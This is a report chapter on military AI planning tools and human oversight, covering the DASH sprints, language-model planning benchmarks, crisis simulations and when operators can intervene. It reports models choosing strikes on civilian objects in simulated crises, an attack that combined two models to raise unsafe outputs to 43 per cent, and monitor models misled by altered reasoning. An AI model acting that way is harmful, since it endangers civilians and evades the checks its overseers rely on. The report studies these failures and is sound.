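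## Courses of action proposed by machines

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan that states which forces do what, when and where. A staff usually prepares several so that the commander can choose, and each must pass some tests before it reaches her. A COA is feasible if the force can carry it out with the people, equipment and time it has. Software may quickly propose a cruise missile mission, for example, but the mission cannot go ahead if a squadron's two free pilots lack the qualification for it. A COA is acceptable if the likely gain justifies the likely losses and the plan stays within the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. It is consistent with intent if it would achieve what the commander wants within the limits she has set. American joint doctrine also requires the options to differ in substance and each to be complete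 enough to carry out.

Suppose the port's commander has to get fuel to the radar station behind the hills before dawn. Sending fully loaded trucks over the hills is infeasible because a bridge on that route cannot bear their weight. Sending them along the coast with the port's only jamming crew as escort is feasible but inconsistent with her order to protect the fuel terminal. Sending them along the coast without an escort is feasible and consistent with the order, but whether it is acceptable depends on how much danger to the drivers she will tolerate. Software can easily compare a truck's weight with the bridge's limit, but it can detect the conflict with her order only if the order is in a form it can check.

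### How software generates and compares plans

An optimiser, such as one that assigns interceptors to threats, searches for the plan that scores best on a stated measure within stated limits. For the convoy, its designers would list the choices (route, load, departure time and escort), write the limits as inequalities, such as departure time + travel time ≤ 05:30, and define the harm to minimise. A limit that nobody entered has no effect, so the optimiser may assign drivers who have been awake since the previous morning. It also tends to favour plans that benefit from data errors, because a route scores better if someone has underestimated its danger.

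A simulation tests a plan against a modelled enemy, usually many times with random variation. Suppose it runs two plans for the convoy 1,000 times each. In the first, the trucks take the coast road. They arrive on time in 900 runs, and the enemy destroys them in 100. In the second, half-loaded trucks cross the hill bridge in two trips. They survive every run but finish late in 250. Let *L* be the harm from losing the convoy and *D* the harm from a late delivery. The coast road is better when 0.10 × *L* < 0.25 × *D*, that is, when losing the convoy is less than 2.5 times as bad as delivering late. The commander has to judge how much worse the loss would be. The figure of 100 losses also depends on an assumption about how often the enemy watches the coast road. More runs would make the figure more precise but would not improve that assumption.

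A large language model can read orders, intelligence summaries and supply reports as they are and draft a plan in the staff's own format, without anyone first writing equations. But the draft may exceed a bridge's weight limit, even if one of the documents states it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that these models do only a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word and will make things up when a task requires more. The argument is weaker against a model that passes a routing problem to an optimiser, though the model must still state the problem correctly.

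Some military projects combine these methods. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, which uses language models, simulation and automated wargaming to draft plans and orders, initially for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose a team for the project that included Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. In such a system, a language model could turn the commander's order into limits, an optimiser could search for plans and a simulation could test them. If the model left out the order to protect the terminal, the later stages would work correctly on the wrong problem. An officer should therefore review the limits before the search begins.

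### The DASH experiments

The best-known public trials of machine-generated plans are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software developers work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The developers build small programs, each for one step of a decision.

The first DASH sprint took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

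For DASH 2, in July 2025, six industry teams and one military team built tools to find the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, 2025) says that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy on par with human performance. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

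Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gave Breaking Defense a less favourable account of the machine plans' quality. He said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools had produced ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the tools' plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. His account and the official one could both be true if people's plans were often faulty too, which the next experiment makes plausible.

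The size of the speed-up also depends on how it is measured. Claude's figures imply 400 times as many plans per second, but a set of plans was ready only 120 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the experiments' director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that machines made recommendations 16 times faster. This lower figure may include the time operators spent with the tools, but the accounts do not explain the difference.

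Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to check the options for one problem. Collins adds that the systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Ranking lets the officer start with the most promising options, but she may never check the ones ranked lowest.

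DASH 3, in September 2025, required fuller plans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, describes a "Battle COA" as a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent. Ohlund's example is a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming. Machines can work out many such options and keep several open while events develop. In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and one military team. Their tasks included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled naval vessel.

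People typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and assessors considered 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool. Ohlund said that the machines produced plans in under a minute and were up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. Cutting 19 minutes to one would be a reduction of about 95 per cent, so the two figures do not quite match. His team observed no hallucinations (made-up outputs). Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

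In May 2026, the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, the first Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, which combined tools developed separately in earlier sprints (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that initial trends showed much faster decisions but that the data analysis was still under way.

Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) says its task was to build modular tools that recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action. A Space Force member led the crew, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. The participants ran competing companies' applications through an "orchestrator", an interface that the government owns, so the government can replace one company's tool without rebuilding the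 rest. Researchers measured runs with and without the vendors' tools, but Henley gives no figures for speed or viability. DASH 3 therefore remains the main numerical evidence that machine plans can be better as well as faster.

### How far the DASH 3 comparison holds

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is for the human participants as a whole. The best of several scores is likely to owe something to luck. If six tools each had a true success rate of 80 per cent and assessors scored 30 plans from each, the best would typically score about 89 per cent. Picking the best tool could therefore explain part of the machine's lead, but hardly all 49 points. The other tools' results would show whether a headquarters could expect similar performance from whichever one it bought.

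Differences in preparation could have had a larger effect. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, from general guidance to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. But the company that made the best tool had converted the data to a common form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The human crews had to remember the material under deliberate time pressure. The experiment therefore partly compared people reading new documents with software whose developers had already processed them. If a new briefing reached the port at night, someone would have to convert it before the one-minute planning could start.

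The operators were also working outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems involved other domains, and one enlisted participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Staffs do face unfamiliar problems in war, so that was realistic, but a real headquarters would normally call in an electronic warfare specialist before planning against a strange signal. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what a trained and complete staff would achieve.

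The experimenters used unclassified approximations of real networks and weapons data because approving new software for classified systems can take months. This disadvantaged the operators, who were used to the real figures. It also left unclear how well the tools would work with real data, including the incomplete reports and home-made spreadsheets that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found in existing headquarters. People simulated the weather by announcing effects such as airfield closures, so DASH 3 was a weak test of whether the tools had stopped making the weather-related errors Claude described after DASH 2.

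Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took 19 minutes each, cutting this step to one minute would save 18 minutes out of 247, or about 7 per cent. Real steps differ in length, and software might speed up others too. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

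DASH 3 supports the narrower conclusion that, with well-prepared data, at least one tool could apply a large set of unfamiliar facts quickly and consistently, while people under pressure forgot some of them. A larger experiment with the same set-up would repeat the same imbalances, so it would not support a broader conclusion.

An independent trial would need organisers who neither sell nor sponsor the tools, and scenarios the developers had never seen. Crews would include the specialists a real headquarters has, and would solve some problems with a tool and others without, in random order. They would start from the same raw documents in both cases, and the measured time would include converting data and checking the machine's plans. Assessors would score all plans in one format, without knowing which came from a machine, against criteria the organisers had published beforehand. They would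 then play the plans out against an opponent who could deceive the planners. The organisers would report every tool's results and the number of plans used to calculate each percentage. The July 2026 event met part of this standard by measuring crews with and without tools, but the vendors saw the measurements for each trial and could adjust their software to suit the test.

### Language models in planning tests and crisis simulations

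Before a staff develops courses of action, it must analyse the mission by working out what its orders require, which facts it can rely on, what limits apply and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty language models do this. Three of the four researchers work for the vendor Scale AI.

Planning experts wrote ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents. At 1,800 characters a page, a set ran to between 20 and 135 pages. In one crisis, the United States protects Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change, which staffs must keep separate from the protective operation. The experts listed 1,257 requirements for a sound analysis across the ten crises, including recognising the tension between those two tasks. They also listed specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.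 The score is

(weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / total weight of requirements.

A critical requirement and a critical mistake each have a weight of 9, so one cancels out the other. A perfect analysis scores 1.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right, for a score of 0.574. The models in the main comparison met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement. They met 72 per cent of the requirements on stated limits, but only 31 per cent of those on what the commander needs to know before deciding. With more reasoning effort, some scores rose and others fell, by at most 0.08.

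About 60 per cent of the missed requirements were omitted entirely, while under 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. For example, one brief by Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners" although a table in the documents named seven governments. The phrase is not false, but a staff cannot arrange bases or overflight with unnamed partners. An officer who reads such a brief only for errors will miss most of its faults. She needs her own list of what it should contain, and making that list uses up some of the time the model saved. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical.

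The 62 per cent cannot show whether models are better or worse than human staffs, because no planners wrote briefs for comparison. Each brief would take a planning team a week or more. Experts also disagree about what counts as meeting a requirement. When four planners graded the same 190 items, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model graded all the briefs and matched the planners' majority on 78 per cent of the items that had one, but it was less reliable on mistakes than on requirements. The briefs were also limited to 3,000 words, and removing the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, and a staff relying on that model would have needed a replacement at once.

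A plan must also be lawful to be acceptable. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models for accuracy and refusal across different types of military decision, using 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics rules. They found critical gaps in the models' safety for military use, and argue that ordinary safety tests do not cover these rules. However, a model that can answer a question about the law may still propose unlawful actions several moves into a crisis.

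Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as agents in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. All three models selected attacks on civilian objects, which violate the principle of distinction in the law of war, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. A measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a test of single decisions would have missed.

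Drinkall used off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Newer models have replaced these three, and the rates depend on which actions the simulation offered. The agents chose their own strikes, whereas a planning aid would propose strikes to an officer, who might reject them. The difference between models is more useful than the rates themselves, because it means that a force's choice of model affects how much risk to civilians its draft plans will tend to carry.

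### From test results to fielded behaviour

Even a well-designed test covers only the cases that testers try. To rely on the results, a force needs an assurance case, which is a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. Suppose the claim is that a planning tool almost never proposes leaving the fuel terminal undefended, and the evidence is 300 trials without such a proposal. The force can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, but only if the trials are independent and the tool behaves in the port as it did in the laboratory.

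In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether such assumptions hold for AI agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from American, British and NATO documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, in four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
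| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections well enough for a sample to represent the rest | It composes new actions, chooses its own sources and may gain new tools after certification |
| Stability | Trials are repeatable, evidence stays valid until someone changes the system, and the objective stays fixed | Early differences affect later steps, memory accumulates and priorities shift |
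| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text that no specification fixes in advance |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | The system is hard to understand, keeps changing and delegates work, which leaves the operator less time |

One of their examples shows why sampling becomes difficult. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main force advances, moving the unit that screens it. The first move is routine, but the second leaves the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might try only one.

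An agent that keeps a picture of the sea in memory from one watch to the next passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed, and the relieving officer may be unable to tell them apart. The agent's behaviour can change as it accumulates this material, making earlier test evidence out of date. Because its software version stays the same, nothing prompts the force to test it again.

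Combining agents creates faults that tests of each agent alone cannot reveal. For example, when separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions for the same units. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment with two language models that were not part of a command system. Each model complied with fewer than 3 per cent of attempts to obtain unsafe outputs, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

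Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims, such as that a planning agent is reliable. They derive ten narrower claims for the first three groups, which testers could support if the methods mature. Four of the main ideas are easier to follow with the port's planning agent as an example:

- A bounded mission envelope limits the claim to a stated role and setting, such as planning convoys within 50 km of the port from five named data sources. Makers of self-driving cars use a similar method, but an enemy will try to create conditions outside the envelope.
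- Trajectory-grounded correctness means judging the steps as well as the final plan. If the agent reached a good route by misreading the bridge's weight limit, it fails.
- Executable constraints are rules that software checks before an action takes effect. A rule could block any order that moves the jamming crew, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for "respect the commander's intent".
- Characterised variance means running the same problem repeatedly, with the same model, tools and starting memory, to measure how much the plans differ. Later changes then stand out against this normal variation.

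Language models can help to review an agent's steps, but they need validation too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a language model judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Some evidence can come only from use in the field. A force could keep a frozen copy of the agent, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the working version. It could also set an expiry date for the test evidence.

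The review relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without experiments on fielded systems. Many of the proposed remedies are also at an early stage. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that laboratory results predict performance in the field, but they did not measure how inaccurate such predictions would be. An agent that keeps no memory and has a fixed set of tools would raise fewer of these difficulties than one that learns across a campaign.

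### Agent Network

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. The contractors include Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. The department promises to deliver on a tight schedule, with "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement contains no test criteria or results.

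The promise would mean more if the department attached it to narrow claims. For example, testers could examine the options agents generate against ships in one sea area from a fixed list of sources, and record which sources the agents consulted. A separate program could block any option that includes a place on the no-strike list. The network will connect agents from different suppliers, so testers would have to evaluate it as a whole, and again when a supplier changes its part. If the agents keep memory between sessions, the results would also need an expiry date. DASH provides little of this evidence, because its sprints evaluated prototypes over two weeks, whereas Agent Network is supposed to run continuously.

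An anonymous defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are beginning to deploy agents and that people can build their own. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. This is one person's opinion about the whole department, but testers cannot define the system they are testing unless they know which agents are connected.

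The Department of War says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. However, the agents still filter the options the commander sees, and she may be prone to automation bias. Supervisability is the only group for which Richard and colleagues assessed no remedies, because doing so requires studying operators as well as software. They advise recording which recommendations operators reject and why. If officers approve nearly everything, the approval rate alone cannot show whether the options were good or whether the officers had stopped examining them.

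## When a human intervenes

Intervention is any act by which a person permits, changes or stops what a machine does or is about to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. An officer who approves nearly every plan from a planning agent may have stopped examining the plans, but her approval is still an intervention because no plan goes ahead without it.

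They add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have enough control to do it. The port's watch officer might see that the software has mislabelled a rescue flight but be unable to change the label. Or she might have a stop button but be unable to tell from the screen what the software is about to do. In either case, others may hold her responsible for an accident she had no real chance of preventing.

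### Forms of intervention

| Form | Example at the port | Last moment at which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | The commander forbids fire over the town | Before the machine starts work or loses contact |
| Approving | She releases the jamming order | When the action has to begin |
| Vetoing | An officer cancels a launch during a countdown | The end of the countdown |
| Correcting | He relabels a track as a rescue helicopter | Before the next step uses the wrong label |
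| Taking over | An operator steers a patrol drone by hand | While she can still learn the situation in time |
| Switching off | The crew shuts down automatic firing | Before the weapon leaves, unless the crew can recall it |

A human who corrects an error can keep the rest of the software's work, but the software has to update every later step that relied on the error. Suppose an officer relabels a track after the software has assigned an interceptor to it. If the software changes the symbol on the screen without recalculating the assignment, the crew will see the correct label while the system carries out a plan based on the old one.

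Switching off an autonomous system is safe only if it is safe for the system to do nothing. If a ship's crew shuts down its defences during a missile attack, the ship is unprotected, and if a drone's software stops in mid-air, the drone will fall. Designers therefore have to specify what the system does when someone stops it. For example, a drone could hover or fly home, and an air-defence battery could hold its fire but keep tracking targets.

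An operator who takes over needs to know what has been happening. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an uncrewed boat that must hold its position to launch a weapon. If a current pushes it or seaweed fouls its propeller, the software adds engine power. The boat stays in place, so a supervisor may notice nothing until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly drifts. Cowen and Williams call automation that fails this way brittle. They propose graceful degradation, in which the system warns people that it is compensating, reports how fast the deviation is growing, and reduces the automation before it fails. An operator who takes over after such a warning has some time to send a diver or another boat.

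### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a human approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless a human objects. An attentive officer can get the same result under either arrangement, but if no answer comes in time, the machine acts only under management by exception.

Let *s* be the probability that nobody responds in time and *p* the probability that the machine's proposal is right. Let *M* be the harm from failing to carry out a right proposal and *W* the harm from carrying out a wrong one. If everyone who responds does so correctly, the expected harm per proposal is

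*s* × *p* × *M* under consent, and *s* × (1 − *p*) × *W* under exception.

Exception is the better default when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. Since *s* appears in both expressions, it cancels out. The choice of default therefore matters more when a crew often fails to respond, but which default is better stays the same.

For example, suppose that 95 per cent of proposals are right and that failing to act on a right one does 10 units of harm. Jamming a harmless aircraft does 2 units, and shooting one down does 300. The expected harm from not acting on a proposal is then 9.5 units (0.95 × 10). The expected harm from acting is 0.1 units for jamming (0.05 × 2), which favours exception, and 15 units for interceptors (0.05 × 300), which favours consent. The port could therefore use different defaults for different actions, even with the same software and crew.

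The weak point of this calculation is *p*, because unanswered proposals are not a random sample. Most of them occur during heavy attacks, when more of the tracks are hostile, which raises *p*, but decoys, debris and friendly aircraft also crowd the screen, which lowers it. People who respond also make mistakes, and the default may affect how many. Cowen and Williams prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged and so should reduce automation bias. They would use exception only when there is almost no time to respond. They cite earlier research on how people supervise automation, but report no experiment comparing the two arrangements.

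A system that works by exception acts unless the officer vetoes the action. Her silence is ambiguous, since it may mean that she agrees, that she has not looked, or that her veto did not get through. If the enemy jams the link to an uncrewed boat that works this way, the boat will proceed even if she vetoes the action. Designers can make the boat check, before it acts, that the officer's console still responds. This ensures that she could have objected, but it also lets the enemy stop the boat by jamming the link.

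If nobody answers, the software could default to a step short of the full action, such as turning a camera towards the track, sounding a louder alarm or passing the request to a second officer. These steps gain information or attention and are easy to undo, but they take time.

### What triggers a request for a human

Few crews could approve every step a machine takes, so designers have to specify when it should request approval. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which a person notices a fault and judges whether to override the machine. The machine can request a handover, but if its software has not registered a fault, someone has to notice the fault unprompted.

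The most obvious trigger for human intervention is an action with serious or irreversible consequences, such as firing a missile. Software can use this trigger only if someone has listed the serious actions beforehand, and the same action may be routine at one moment and disastrous at another. Moving a camera is normally harmless, but not if it is the only one covering the road behind the fuel terminal. Several small steps can also have serious consequences together without any of them triggering a request to a human. A list of actions also leaves out inaction, yet letting a drone fly past the last gun that could reach it is as irreversible as firing.

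Low confidence is another common trigger. The software calculates a probability for its answer and refers the decision to a person if that probability is below a threshold. But a system can give a wrong answer a high probability. For example, a classifier trained only on survey drones and rescue flights may label a new attack drone as a survey drone with 97 per cent confidence, because it has to divide all its probability between those two labels. The confidence figure comes from the same model as the error, so it is not an independent check.

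Suppose that software classifies 1,000 tracks. It assigns high confidence to 900 of them and classifies 99 per cent of those correctly, so 9 are wrong. It refers the other 100 to the watch officer, and its best guess is wrong for 30 of them. Even if she corrects all 30, the software does not refer the other 9 errors to her, and an adversary will try to make his aircraft look like those 9 tracks. Raising the confidence threshold enough to catch them could mean referring nearly all 1,000 tracks.

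A random check of confident answers does not depend on the model's estimate. If the officer examines 2 per cent of the 900, or 18 tracks, she has only about one chance in six of finding any of the 9 errors. The check offers little protection on a given night, but over many nights it would reveal the error rate and give the port grounds to retrain the classifier. Gaube and colleagues call this slower intervention systemic oversight, and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time.

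The software can ask an officer to look at conflicting data even when it is confident, for example when the radar shows an aircraft climbing and the camera shows it descending. But sensors also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as fog or a badly aligned camera, and a crew that gets an alert for each disagreement will learn to dismiss the alerts. Agreement can also mislead, because two displays may draw on the same faulty radar track. The software also has to compare the original reports, because merging them into a single track may remove the conflict before it is detected.

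Departure from the approved mission limits is the easiest trigger to define exactly. A program can check whether a drone has left its area, exceeded its time or met a type of target outside its orders. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes a related arrangement on the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean on its own. A person takes over remotely when the vessel needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. However, limits cover only what the people who set them foresaw. If a ferry takes a new route through an area that the commander has approved for firing, the system is still within its limits, although the reason for approving the area no longer holds. A drone that miscalculates its position, perhaps because the enemy is sending false satellite signals, may also leave its area without detecting that it has done so.

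Operator workload differs from the other triggers because it concerns the person's condition rather than the machine's task. The software could refer doubtful tracks to the watch officer while her queue is short and call in a second officer when it grows. The second officer needs time to learn the situation, so the call has to come early. If there is no second officer and the software refers fewer tracks when the first is busy, it will involve people least during the heaviest attacks, when a mistake may do the most harm. A measure of workload also does not show whether the officer understands what is on her screen, and she may have missed something even when her queue is empty.

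A force can combine these triggers, but each one it adds increases the number of requests for human intervention. The best trigger to start with is the consequences of an action, because a rule that sends every missile launch to a person still works when the classifier is confidently wrong. The other triggers can then flag cases that the list of serious actions leaves out.

### The intervention window

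A request is useful only if the person has time to answer it. The intervention window opens when a person can first see what a machine proposes or does, and closes at the last moment it can be changed. Working backwards from the threat's arrival gives the window's length.

In an invented example, a missile 60 km from the port flies straight towards it at 300 m/s and will arrive in 200 seconds. The defenders have to destroy it at least 10 km away, so that debris does not hit the port, and it covers those last 10 km in about 33 seconds. The interceptor takes 40 seconds to reach it, and the crew needs 10 seconds to prepare the launch. The software takes 20 seconds to form a track, evaluate the threat and display a recommendation. The window is therefore

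200 − 33 − 40 − 10 − 20 = 97 seconds.

| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The radar detects the missile |
| 20 | The officer sees the alert and the recommendation |
| 117 | Last moment to order the launch |
| 127 | The interceptor leaves |
| 167 | It meets the missile 10 km from the port |
| 200 | The missile would have reached the port |

If the officer needs 75 seconds to examine the evidence and decide, she can judge this alert with 22 seconds to spare. If a second missile with the same timing appears at the same moment, she has only those 22 seconds to judge it, 53 fewer than she needs. Under consent, the port then does not fire at the second missile, while under exception it fires without anyone having judged the case. A human therefore judges only the first missile, although the label "in the loop" or "on the loop" is the same for both.

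Alerts are easier to handle when they arrive one after another, but the more there are, the further apart they have to be. One officer can judge two alerts if they arrive at least 53 seconds apart. Three evenly spaced alerts have to be at least 64 seconds apart, because the delay from each judgement carries over to the next. In a long attack, the required interval approaches 75 seconds, the time each judgement takes.

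Faster software has limited benefit because the shortage is of human attention. Even if processing took no time, the window would grow only to 117 seconds, while two simultaneous alerts need 150. A radar that detected the missile 16 km further out would add the 53 seconds currently missing. A second officer might also close the gap, as might a display that let one officer judge both missiles as a single raid.

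The form of intervention also changes the length of the window. If the crew can destroy its own interceptor in flight until 5 seconds before impact, the last moment to stop the attack moves from 117 to 162 seconds after detection. The window for a veto is then 142 seconds, still 8 seconds too short to judge two alerts in turn. The port also loses an interceptor each time the officer stops an attack this way.

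A faster missile shortens the window for judgement more than proportionally. If the missile flew twice as fast, at 600 m/s, it would arrive in 100 seconds and cover the last 10 km in about 17. Processing, launch preparation and the interceptor's flight would take as long as before, so the window would shrink by about six-sevenths, from 97 seconds to about 13. The 75 seconds is at best an average. Some judgements take longer, and people make different mistakes when hurried, so a window that just fits the average will often be too short.

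### Deciding in advance

In 13 seconds, the officer can neither examine the evidence nor usefully approve a launch. The commander can still intervene by setting limits beforehand, when she has hours to consider them. Devitt calls a formal version of this an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

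Before signing such a directive, commanders would study the system in simulation at a pace that people can follow. Devitt would slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, so that people could work through each decision, and speed it up for an undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. For a swarm, commanders would study how the results varied across many fast trials. They would then state what the system may do and remain accountable for it.

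The comparison with medicine has limits. Patients direct what happens to their own bodies, while a commander's directive affects other people, including civilians who have not agreed to it. A doctor can interpret an unclear instruction at the bedside, but a machine with 13 seconds cannot consult anyone. An enemy, unlike an illness, will also try to create situations that the directive does not cover. Devitt proposes a method and leaves the specific legal and operational limits to those who draw up each directive.

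Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes a simple form of advance permission. When a missile defence system detects a threat and all its subsystems show a green signal, it can respond on its own within set parameters. Such rules are easy to test because they give the same output for the same input. Scherrenburg warns of unforeseen circumstances outside those parameters. The system could also make a mistake within them, because a green signal may show only that the equipment works. For example, the radar, launcher and data link could all be green while the target is a rescue flight with a failed transmitter.

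A careful permission would therefore limit the harm that a mistake can do. The port's commander could allow automatic fire only to seaward, until dawn, and at objects faster than any helicopter, using no more than four interceptors. The limit on interceptors is useful against errors that nobody foresaw, because it stops the system from repeating a mistake all night.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

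Limits and triggers determine when people get involved, but designers also have to decide what humans and automation each contribute. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming for Critical Command and Control Functions*, Irandoust and Benaskeur (2020) propose dividing the work of threat evaluation and response planning according to the distinct strengths of each. They also discuss how this division affects human and mission performance, and whether it conforms to the principles of meaningful human control. That phrase is widely used but disputed, and refers to people having enough influence over the use of force to be responsible for it.

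Under such a division, the software at the port might calculate arrival times and check identification signals for every track, while an officer assesses intent and corrects doubtful identities. To plan the response, the software would work out which interceptors can reach which threats, and the commander would set the value of each defended asset and choose among the options. This gives the software and the people work that suits them, but it does not ensure that the people finish in time. An officer's judgement of intent, even if better than the software's, does not improve the result if it comes after the last moment to launch.

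Cowen and Williams, who work for the contractor Monterey Technologies, consider how time affects the division of work between humans and automation. They compare in-the-loop and on-the-loop control for defending against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They define a human in the loop as having complete control to start or stop the automation, and a human on the loop as controlling only the planning of what it will do. Their "on the loop" gives the human less control than the usual meaning, in which a human can stop an action under way, and is closer to setting limits beforehand.

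They say it is not yet clear which form gives better rapid responses. They consider in-the-loop control mandatory during testing, training and early fielding. On-the-loop control may then follow as a precautionary phase before anyone considers removing the human. A force could count how often a person's correction prevented a mistake in the early phase, which would indicate what it might lose by moving to the next phase.

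To gather evidence, Cowen and Williams propose a testbed in which experts repeatedly choose the better of two machine-made strike plans and give their reasons. Software would learn from these choices. Cowen and Williams report no results. The trials they describe would show which plans experts prefer, but comparing the two forms of control would require crews to face the same attacks under each, with the same time limits and some wrong recommendations among the right ones.

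### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets out American policy on autonomy in weapons. The department describes the directive's purpose as minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The current text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software.

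The directive requires that systems allow for human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise that judgement before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the original nor the revised version makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment. Tan counts the time available among the relevant factors. In the port example, 97 seconds may well be enough for one missile and 22 seconds may not be enough for the next, but the directive sets no threshold that an official could use to approve or reject the system.

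The directive counts weapons as autonomous if they can choose and attack targets on their own after someone has activated them. Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning a person can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Tan uses an imagined example to show how uncertain the boundary between the two categories is. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a drone swarm against that formation. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the commander selected.

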